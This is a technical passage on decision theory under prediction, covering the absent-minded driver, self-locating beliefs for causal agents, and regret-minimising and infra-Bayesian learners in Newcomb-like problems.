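The other party can also be the same person a few minutes later. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The intersections look alike, and he knows he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

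He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two intersections. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He does better by leaving it to chance each time. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the trip is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he reaches an intersection. He always gets to the first one, and on this plan he gets to the second on two trips out of three. So out of every five intersections he meets, three are first ones, and his credence that he is at the first should be 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders p, both for this intersection and for any later one. At the first intersection the whole trip is still ahead of him, and at the second he will get 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise. The value of p is now

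3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The driver's expected payoff is 8/5 under his plan of p = 2/3, but it would be 9/5 at p = 1/3. He regrets his plan by 1/5, although he has only reached an intersection, as he knew he would.

Switching to 1/3 doesn't remove the regret. A driver who plans on 1/3 should be 3/4 confident that he is at the first intersection, and by the same reasoning he would then prefer 1/2. The only probability he would not want to revise this way is 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19, so avoiding this kind of regret lowers his expected payoff by about 0.15 per trip.

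The regret disappears if the driver can change only what he does at the present intersection, while his probability of continuing at the other stays at 2/3. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first intersection, he has a one-in-three chance of 4 and a two-in-three chance of 1, which averages 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent between the two, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

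### Which choices the driver can change

Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and think neither is valid in every case. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept only the second and deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can determine what he does there "and not at the other intersection". In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should then assume that a change of mind is a one-off and no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. Evidential theorists ask much the same question of a causal agent that defects against its copy.

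Gilboa (1997) argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that such problems should be described so that no agent meets the same choice twice on one path. The driver becomes two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both follow the same strategy, each exits with probability 1/3, as the driver planned in the bar. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The average payoff is then 2, which a driver who can't tell the intersections apart can't achieve.

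Holding the other choice fixed counts against the best policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma but, surprisingly, supports it in the driver's case, where changing both choices together counts against it. The driver's credences explain this difference.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, illustrate these credences with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection. Before setting off, the passenger thinks there is a 1/4 chance of ending up at the motel. At an intersection he should think the chance is 1/3, although he has learned nothing new. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the motel is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an intersection. He is right to buy there, because he will buy a ticket at every intersection he reaches and gain an average of $5 per trip, since he holds two tickets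 whenever the car reaches the motel.

The passenger's credence counts a trip once for each intersection it reaches. That suits tickets, since he buys one at each intersection, but the driver gets his payoff only once per trip. When the driver imagines changing both choices, he counts the benefit of exiting at the second intersection twice, once in case he is already there and once in case he is at the first and gets there later, which makes exiting look better than it is. If he holds the other choice fixed, he counts each effect only once. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, diagnoses the same problem in another version of the sum, in which the driver's credence changes with p and the best p comes out near 0.53.

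He could instead count by trips, giving each possible trip its ordinary probability and dividing that equally among the intersections on it. Under the original plan, his credence that he is at the first intersection would then be 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein report a result by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern that a plan is worth the same at an intersection as it was in the bar when probabilities are assigned this way. A driver who changes both choices together, and lets these probabilities change with them, therefore also keeps to the original plan.

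Piccione and Rubinstein object that counting by trips can lose the driver money. Suppose a coin toss gives him one intersection after heads and two after tails, and that all look the same. At each one, somebody offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A driver who counts by trips is 50% confident of heads, so he accepts every time. He wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents. However, he makes this mistake only if he judges each bet separately. If he treats his acceptances as a single policy, he sees that he would lose $2 after tails, and he refuses.

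Dai asks why the driver doesn't recompute the original plan at each intersection, as an updateless agent would. The driver then doesn't need to estimate where he is. Unlike the method of Aumann and his colleagues, this also works when he can't randomise. In that case, his best plan is to continue at both intersections, for a payoff of 1. But a driver who is sure he will continue is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting now has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1 for continuing. A driver who is sure he will exit must be at the first intersection, so continuing looks better. Neither plan passes the causal test, even though continuing is clearly the better one.

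### Cooperating because one might be the copy

Beliefs about where or which one is in a situation are called self-locating, and they might let a causal agent cooperate with a copy or take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this works. Their starting point is the idea, which Neal also uses, that a predictor may have to simulate the agent. If the agent gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation, then one-boxing is better by causal reckoning by

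0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

since in the simulation its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. With these prizes, any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough.

An agent's exact credence that it is a simulation matters more when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the small prize is $1,000, the large one is $2,500, and a predictor is 75% accurate because he simulates the agent half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Before the prediction, the expected payoff is $1,875 for one-boxing and $1,625 for two-boxing. A causal agent that counts each occasion on which it might be choosing, as the passenger does, gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation. It therefore expects about $167 more from one-boxing and chooses the better policy. A causal agent that counts by whole histories gives that probability as only 1/4, so it expects $125 more from two-boxing and chooses the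 worse policy. Philosophers call the first agent a thirder and the second a halfer, after a puzzle about a sleeper who may wake once or twice.

The same method works for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the agent is sure that both players cooperate, and thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy. Cooperating lowers the original's payoff from 5 to 3 if the agent is the original, and raises it from 0 to 3 if the agent is the copy. The average gain is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so cooperating is ratifiable. Defecting isn't, because an agent sure that both players defect would expect cooperating to raise the original's payoff by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

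This argument assumes that the agent cares about the original's payoff even if it turns out to be the copy. If each player cares only about its own payoff, not knowing which player it is makes no difference, and defecting is still better by causal reasoning. The agent also has to be unsure which player it is. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins with differently coloured shoes. An agent that sees blue shoes on its own feet and knows that its copy wears red ones has no ordinary reason to think it might be the copy, so a causal agent goes back to defecting. They therefore allow an agent to give credence to being any party whose behaviour depends on its own, on the grounds that perhaps only an entity's behaviour or function should matter. This restores cooperation, but it requires an agent that sees blue shoes on its own feet to give some credence to being the player in red ones.

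### When the causal test finds the best policy

The general result concerns an agent that chooses a probability for each of finitely many acts. Predictors, copies and other "dependants" act with probabilities that depend on the agent's. Cooper and colleagues assume that this dependence is smooth, so a tiny change in the agent's policy never makes a dependant's policy jump. They also assume that each act is drawn independently once everyone's probabilities are fixed. A policy passes their causal test if it is ratifiable for an agent that can change only its present act.

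Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that the best plan passes a test of this kind when the only other choices are the agent's own, as in the driver's case. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to all cases where the other choices depend smoothly on the agent's policy. With suitable self-locating beliefs, a policy passes exactly when shifting its probabilities slightly towards any act would not raise its value as judged in advance. The best policy therefore passes, because no shift can improve it.

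But other policies can pass too, as one of their examples shows. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Theodora wakes twice with no memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority did and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as equally likely to be any of seven deciders, six of them simulations.

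Her policy, judged in advance, is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest at p ≈ 0.88. Cooperating there gains her about 1/3 on average if she is a simulation, because she may tip the majority, and loses her 2 if she is not. The expected gain of 6/7 × 1/3 equals the expected loss of 1/7 × 2, so the policy passes.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Value in advance | Policy regret | Passes the causal test? |
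|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 0.11 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | 0.52 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.11 | No |

Outright defection passes because a single simulation can't change the majority if all the others defect. The policy at 0.36 is the worst, but gain and loss happen to balance there too. So a causal agent with these beliefs could follow the worst policy and have no reason to switch.

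In another version of the example, Theodora's dependence on Dorothea involves a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. The best policy is to cooperate outright, and Cooper and colleagues show that it passes whether Dorothea gives probability 2/3 or 5/6 to being Theodora. If nothing Dorothea could observe favours one figure over the other, these probabilities look more like weights chosen to get the right answer than beliefs about who she is.

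### When no self-locating belief helps

Cooper and colleagues prove that smoothness and independence are both necessary. To see why, suppose a predictor runs two simulations of the agent, one as a backup, and leaves box B empty only if both take two boxes. The prizes are the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000.

If the simulations randomise independently, the best policy is to take two boxes one time in 2,000. The agent then occasionally collects the extra $1,000, and the chance that both simulations take two boxes is tiny. This policy passes the causal test. The agent gives probability 2/3 to being a simulation, in which case one-boxing matters only if the other simulation takes two boxes, so it gains 1/2,000 × $1,000,000 = $500 on average. It gives probability 1/3 to being real, in which case one-boxing costs it $1,000. Weighted by these probabilities, the expected gain and the expected cost of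 one-boxing are both about $333.

Now suppose the agent has no way to randomise, so that both simulations always do the same thing. The best policy is to take one box and get $1,000,000. But an agent sure of this policy will reason that if it is a simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the other simulation will take one box and the predictor will fill box B anyway. If it is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. Two-boxing therefore looks better as long as the agent gives any credence at all to being real. (Two-boxing doesn't pass either, since an agent sure of it would expect to fill the box by switching in a simulation.)

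The same thing happens when the simulations' reports change abruptly with the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent can randomise, but each simulation reads its probabilities and reports "two boxes" if there is any chance of two-boxing. The best policy is again to take one box for certain, and it fails the causal test for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues' impossibility proof covers all self-locating beliefs that meet two conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that exists, and treat its act as making a difference to what that copy does. Second, it must give no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy. Without the second condition, a committed one-boxer could suppose that it is the second simulation and that the first has already reported "two boxes", in which case its choice would matter.

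The policy of taking one box therefore has no policy regret with this predictor, but a causal agent sure of following it would still want to switch. Changing the agent's beliefs about whether it is being simulated wouldn't change that. It could keep to the policy only if it stopped holding the other simulation's choice fixed, and a causal theorist has no more reason to do that here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

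## Learning by minimizing regret when the environment predicts the learner

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a learning agent doesn't know the rules of the game it is playing. It plays many times and adjusts its choices based on what it earns. Trying each act doesn't avoid the dispute over what an untaken act would have earned, because the result of a trial depends on whether the predictor foresaw that act. Many learning algorithms also measure their progress by a form of regret that already assumes one answer to the dispute.

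### Regret over many rounds

Suppose a learner picks one action in each of T rounds, and every round pays between 0 and 1. Write aₜ for the action it picks in round t and uₜ(a) for what action *a* would pay in that round. The learner's external regret is

R(T) = max over a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ), summed over the rounds

External regret is fixed-state regret added up over the rounds, except that the alternative has to be the same action every time. Suppose a commuter switches between two routes for 100 days and arrives on time on 60 of them. If always taking the first route would have got her there on time on 70 days, and always taking the second on 55, her external regret is 10.

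A learner doesn't know at the start which action will turn out best, so it can't expect zero regret. It can aim for an average regret, R(T)/T, that goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, a property called Hannan consistency. Algorithms can achieve this even when an opponent sets the payoffs to make their regret as large as possible, if they randomize and the opponent can't foresee the draws. A standard algorithm called Exp3 has regret of at most √(7Tk ln k) with k actions. With two actions, this bound is about 312 over 10,000 rounds (0.03 per round) and about 3,115 over a million rounds (0.003 per round).

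### Opponents that react to past actions

External regret makes sense when the learner's actions don't affect later payoffs, as in weather forecasting. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that it loses much of its meaning when an opponent reacts to the learner's past actions. The usual definition compares the action taken in each round with an alternative, given the history that the learner actually produced. It therefore treats the learner as if it could "secretly play" different actions while the opponent reacted to the real ones.

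A learner can also keep its external regret low without learning anything useful. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the opponent makes every action worthless in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action earns almost nothing, but it has hardly any regret because every alternative would have earned almost nothing in those rounds too.

Arora and colleagues therefore introduced policy regret into this setting, comparing the learner's total with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start:

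max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

The payoff in round t now depends on every action up to that round.

External regret and policy regret rank learners differently in a repeated Newcomb's problem with a simple predictor that expects the learner to repeat its last choice. A learner that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 per round after the first, but its external regret is $1,000 per round because the box was already full each time and taking both would have added $1,000. A learner that always takes both boxes has no external regret, though it gets only $1,000 per round. Since external regret here is $1,000 times the number of rounds in which the learner took one box, a Hannan-consistent learner must almost entirely stop one-boxing, which gives it a policy regret of about $999,000 per round.

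The remedy is to make the learner repeat each action for a batch of rounds and to give the algorithm only the batch's average payoff. With batches of 100 rounds, one-boxing averages at least $990,000, because the opaque box can be empty only in the first round of a batch. Two-boxing averages at most $11,000, because the opaque box can be full only in the first round. An ordinary algorithm given only these averages learns to take one box.

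The method works whenever the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, m. If each batch lasts b rounds, with b larger than m, the policy regret is at most

b × R(T/b) + T × m/b + b

The first term is the regret of an algorithm that chooses only once per batch. The second covers the rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. With a suitable batch length, the policy regret of batched Exp3 grows like T^(2/3), so the average regret per round goes to zero.

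No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Every learner has some first action that it takes with positive probability p. The opponent can give zero reward in every later round if the learner began with that action, and the maximum reward if it began with any other. Over T rounds, the expected policy regret is then about p × T, but the external regret is zero because all actions give the same reward after the first round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls an action with irrevocable consequences a trap. If a learner can't tell in advance which first action is a trap, it may take that action and be unable to correct the mistake.

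### Opponents that learn, and opponents that predict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, claim that in some games a learner can't have both low policy regret and low external regret. In their example, the player gets 0 whenever its previous two actions differed. If they were the same, it gets 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. A player that never switches has no policy regret but has an external regret of 1/2 per round, because switching would have earned it 1 every time. But in the example as they sketch it, a player that switches after every second round (A, A, B, B and so on) has no regret of either kind. It gets 1 and 0 alternately, which also averages 1/2.

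They also prove that the conflict disappears when two players learn from each other using stable algorithms, whose behavior would change very little if a few recent moves had been different. Each player then has low policy regret if it has low external regret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two learners with no external regret both end up defecting. Defecting has no policy regret against an independent learner of this kind, because the policy regret in the theorem replaces only the player's most recent moves, and a stable opponent would barely react to a few rounds of cooperation. Against an exact copy, defecting has a policy regret of 2.

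A predictor differs from both kinds of opponent because it reacts to what the learner is about to do. How external regret applies depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it always foresees the act itself, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000 in every round. With these amounts as the payoffs uₜ(a) of the two actions, minimizing external regret leads to one-boxing. If the predictor foresees only the probability with which the learner will take each action, the payoffs depend on that probability. External regret holds it fixed, so two-boxing always earns $1,000 more in the comparison.

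Work on learning with predictions often leaves this choice implicit. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) is unusual in acknowledging that its results implicitly rely on CDT, and it leaves the questions that Newcomb's problem raises for later work.

### Less regret and less reward

In Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's version of Newcomb's problem, regret and reward rise together. The predictor there foresees only p, the probability that the agent takes option 1, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than option 1. The agent's expected reward is

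1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

and its regret is p²/4.

| Probability of option 1 | Expected reward | Regret | Best option's payoff ÷ reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

If the learner faces this problem repeatedly, Hannan consistency requires the average of p²/4 to go to zero. The learner must therefore almost always take option 2, and its average reward falls to 1/4, the lowest possible. The last column shows that measuring regret as a ratio, as some computer scientists do, leads to the same result.

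Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a version without the extra payment for option 2. Both options then always pay 1/4 + p/2, so no policy has any regret. A learner that always takes option 2 and earns 1/4 is as consistent in Hannan's sense as one that always takes option 1 and earns 3/4. A two-boxer could justify taking option 2 in the first version by saying that it was better each time. In the second version it is never better, but minimizing regret still gives the learner no reason to avoid it.

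### An offer with unavoidable regret

In the second case, the adversarial offer, a deterministic agent can't avoid regret. The agent can take a safe option that pays 1/2, or a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program would take the safe option here and 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the safe option, it gets 1/2, but the risky one would have paid 1. If it takes the risky option, it gets 0, but the safe one would have paid 1/2. Its fixed-state regret is 1/2 either way.

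An agent that could work out every logical consequence of its own program would run into a contradiction. If it knew it would take the safe option, it would also know that the risky one gives a reward of 1 and would take that instead, but if it knew it would take the risky option, it would switch to the safe one. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes that agents know all logical truths, so it cannot consistently recommend either option to a deterministic agent here.

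Repeating the offer doesn't make the agent Hannan consistent. External regret compares the agent with the best single option over all rounds, which is a slightly easier test than comparing it with the best option in each round. If the agent alternates between the two options, it averages 1/4, while always taking either one would have averaged 1/2 with the same offers. Its regret is therefore 1/4 per round, and no other mixture of deterministic choices has lower regret.

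The agent can remove the regret by randomizing. Suppose it takes the safe option with probability p, and whoever makes the offer runs a separate copy of the agent's program with independent random draws. The risky option then yields p on average, so the agent's average payoff is p/2 + (1 − p) × p.

| Probability of the safe option | Expected reward | External regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
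| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At p = 1/2 both options yield 1/2, so the agent has no regret, but it would earn 1/16 more at p = 3/4. Here too, an agent that minimizes its external regret earns less than it could.

Oesterheld and his colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomize in practice. An adversary would need an agent's source code and the exact state of its machine to predict its choice. They still don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on this ability, and they think it implausible to require an agent to randomize for the sake of lower regret.

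### Judging advice by its promises

One criterion for learners ignores the rewards that untaken options would have given. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option to choose and a reward to expect in each round. A hypothesis can be any rule simple enough for the agent to run, such as "take the safe option and expect 1/2". The agent satisfies the criterion if it meets two conditions.

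The first condition is that the agent's estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average in the long run. This alone doesn't constrain the agent's choices, since an agent that chooses badly can meet the condition by expecting little.

The second condition, coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this only finitely many times, the agent needn't do anything about it. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must have evidence for continuing to reject it. To get that evidence, the agent tests the hypothesis by doing what it recommends in some rounds and comparing the reward with the promise. The hypothesis's record is the sum of these differences over all its tests:

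record = Σ (reward − promise), summed over the test rounds

The agent covers the hypothesis if, in the rounds where it keeps rejecting it, this record falls without limit.

In the adversarial offer, the hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 1/2" is always accurate. Its record stays at zero however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round onwards, the agent's own estimate must be at least 1/2. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 1/2 on average, and the risky option yields nothing whenever a deterministic agent takes it. The agent therefore learns to take the safe option in nearly every round. Its fixed-state regret is 1/2 in each of those rounds, but it earns as much as any deterministic agent can.

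Promises are necessary because comparing the average rewards of different rules can mislead the agent. Suppose that in each round the agent is offered some numbers and receives the one it picks as its reward. One rule is to pick the largest, and another is to pick the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one and the largest otherwise. If the agent tests the first rule when all the numbers are low and the second when some are high, the worse rule will have the higher average. With promises, the agent instead compares each rule's reward with what the rule promised in the rounds where it was tested, and the rule of picking the largest number always gets exactly what it promises.

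### An auction among hypotheses

To show that an agent can meet the criterion, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes its bid as the estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

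A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth each time it wins, so it can't keep winning, but its allowance eventually gives it another chance. One suitable rule gives the hypothesis in place i on the list an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the first hypothesis gets about 7.5 and the tenth about 0.075. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount in the long run, yet the total given to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds, goes to zero. That total limits how much the agent can overestimate, to about 12.3 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round.

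Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the risky option and predicts a reward of 1, while a rival can always bid 1/2. The first hypothesis wins once its wealth rises just above 1/2. It then pays everything it has, earns nothing, and must accumulate wealth again before its next win. If it wins in round 1,000, it next wins around round 1,650 and then around round 2,720. The agent never stops testing this hypothesis, but the tests become so rare that the average loss they cause per round approaches zero.

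The agent also needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses have. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option.

### Why these agents take one box

Oesterheld and his colleagues prove that if some option always gives at least a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently work out both the option and the reward, then the agent learns to get at least that much on average. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a deterministic agent that takes option 1 does so with p = 1 and gets 3/4. So whenever the agent tests the hypothesis "take option 1 and expect 3/4", it gets 3/4. The agent therefore learns to get 3/4 on average, which it can do only by taking option 1 nearly every time.

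Oesterheld and his colleagues also prove a version for options with random payoffs. If the agent can efficiently compute an option's average payoff, it eventually earns at least that average. With the usual prizes and a predictor that errs at random in 10% of rounds, the agent eventually earns at least $900,000 per round on average, far more than it would by two-boxing. They say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in such problems, although the agents never compute the conditional probabilities in EDT's formula.

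This doesn't refute the two-boxer. The agent one-boxes because the criterion counts only rewards the agent actually received. A two-boxer can still say that the agent would have earned $1,000 more in every round by taking both boxes, though not that it failed to test this. When the agent tests two-boxing, a predictor that foresees the test leaves box B empty.

### Learning to cooperate

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two such agents that play a game against each other many times, each considering only its reward in the current round. The agents can converge to play arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so two of these agents can learn to cooperate.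 Two learners that minimize external regret can't, because defecting gives a higher payoff in every round whatever the other does.

In ordinary repeated games, far-sighted players may cooperate because they fear later retaliation. These agents don't look ahead, so they need another reason not to defect. In the proof, they cooperate in most rounds without testing anything. In the remaining rounds, which they jointly choose at random, one agent tests an action while the other plays whatever is worst for the tester. An agent therefore tests the hypothesis "defect and expect 5" only when the other agent defects too, and it earns 1. After enough such tests, these results justify rejecting the hypothesis.

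These tests are hardly representative, since an agent that defected in an ordinary round, when the other was cooperating, would get 5. So the theorem shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect that two agents built separately would arrive at it. The criterion also permits much less attractive outcomes. The agents could split their time equally between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only the second agent cooperates. The first would then average 4 and the second 1.5, and both would still satisfy the criterion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the criterion guarantees each agent only an average of 1, the same as for mutual defection.

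The guarantees also hold only in the limit. An agent can do anything for its first million rounds and still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion doesn't help someone who faces Newcomb's problem once. The guarantees also require the learner to face similar problems repeatedly and be able to recover from its mistakes, which rules out environments with traps.

### Reinforcement learning with a predictor

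Most learning programs in use weren't designed with predictors in mind. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when ordinary learning programs meet predictors. It starts with the example of a self-driving car that is tested by driving carefully on some days and aggressively on others. If other drivers can't tell which, careful driving may well come out best. But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that they are timid and cut them off. The other drivers are now responding to the car's policy as well as its current behavior.

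Bell and his colleagues call this kind of problem a Newcomblike decision process, in which the rewards and what happens next can depend on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, as well as on the action it takes. They consider value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The agent does best by always taking one box, which pays 10, while always taking both pays 5. But the learner finds that two-boxing pays 5 more whatever p is, so if it settles on anything, it settles on two-boxing.

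In general, such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions all have the highest expected reward when the predictor's response to the policy is held fixed. If the learner settled on a policy and kept exploring, its estimates would come to match each action's expected reward under that policy, and it would switch if another action had a higher one. The theorem assumes that the estimates become accurate and that the learner eventually stops choosing actions it estimates to be worse. At least one ratifiable policy always exists when small changes in the agent's action probabilities have only small effects on the environment.

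A learner that doesn't explore enough only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes yield the same reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner could settle on one-boxing simply because it stopped trying two-boxing. It could just as easily get stuck on a worse action.

A ratifiable policy can earn much less than the best policy. In another of their examples, the payoff for action 1 is always 1 higher than for action 2, but both payoffs fall by 100 × (p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of action 1. The best policy sets p at 0.505 and earns about 0.5, while the only ratifiable policy, always taking action 1, earns −24.

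### Learners that never settle

A learner may also fail to converge. Suppose that survival is worth 10 to the man whom Death will meet in Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death knows only the probabilities with which he chooses. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and has an expected payoff of 5. A common type of learner puts nearly all its probability on whichever action currently looks best and leaves a small remainder for exploration. It can never settle on equal probabilities, so it keeps switching which city it favors. Even if it visited each city equally often in the long run, it would meet Death almost every time, because Death could predict its choice in each round with near certainty.

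Other learners do better. A softmax learner gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities, and gradually puts more weight on small differences between estimates. Bell and his colleagues simulated it in a version where going to Aleppo yields a reward of 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy as long as it increased that weight slowly enough.

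But they also construct a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy is to take each action with probability 1/3, and whenever the learner gets close to that policy, its observations push it away again.

They suspect that the same thing happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the learner. Their simulated learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles, but they haven't proved that this never stops. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages −3. A learner that always played rock would draw every game and average 0, but it wouldn't keep playing rock because it would learn that paper beats rock.

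The learners in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory take one box while value-based learners take two, largely because of what the predictor can foresee. The auction is deterministic, so a predictor that runs it foresees even the tests, and an agent that tests two-boxing finds the opaque box empty. A value-based learner explores at random, and the predictor knows only the probabilities. If the learner usually takes one box and occasionally tries both, the opaque box is nearly always full, even when it tries both, so two-boxing looks better. If the auction agent also tested hypotheses at random, taking option 1 would no longer guarantee it 3/4, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Trying both acts therefore doesn't settle what the untaken act would have paid, because the result of a trial depends on whether the predictor foresaw it.

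Bell and his colleagues mention another approach, in which the agent learns the value of whole policies. Since the predictor responds to the policy, such a learner could in principle avoid these failures. They leave open how practical this would be, given that there are many more policies than actions.

### Regret against a guaranteed minimum

Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy take another approach, based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose world is too complicated to model fully. Such an agent represents its uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and it values each action by the worst case in the set. It doesn't compare its reward with what any other action would actually have earned. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the worst-case rule to bets on urns. If an agent knows only that between 30% and 70% of the balls in an urn are red, it values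 a bet that pays $100 on red at $30.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider a learner with many models of this kind. Each model gives, for every action, a set of probabilities for what may follow. In each round, nature can choose anything in that set, and its choice may depend on everything the learner has done so far. For a true model M, regret over T rounds is

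T × (the best worst-case reward under M) − (the learner's expected total reward)

with nature making this as large as M allows. For example, suppose the truth is that one action pays between 0.3 and 0.7 on average and another between 0.4 and 0.8. The second action has the better worst case, so a learner that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if the first action would have paid 0.7 every time.

As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes, this is an easier standard than doing as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight. A good reason to relax the standard is that, in a family of problems Appel and Kosoy cite, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They prove that regret by their own standard grows roughly like √T in two broad classes of problems, so average regret goes to zero. Their algorithm for one of these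 classes, in which each round is an episode of several steps, isn't computationally efficient.

The standard is a kind of policy regret when the model includes nature's response to each policy. Appel and Kosoy allow the learner's "action" to be a whole policy for an episode. One could therefore describe a repeated Newcomb's problem by a model in which the box is full 90% of the time if the learner one-boxes and empty 90% of the time if she two-boxes. A learner with low regret against this model would have to one-box nearly always. But this model assumes that the box's contents vary with the policy, and a two-boxer would dispute that assumption before disputing the result.

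*formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* extends the approach to agents that repeatedly face Newcomb's problem (with opaque or transparent boxes) or the counterfactual mugging. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less as functional decision theory recommends in situations like Newcomb's problem.

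Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. With these prizes, 0.55 is the accuracy above which taking one box has lower policy regret than taking both. But the agent was told the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the agent can calculate the best policy, but not that it could discover from experience that the predictor was responding to it.

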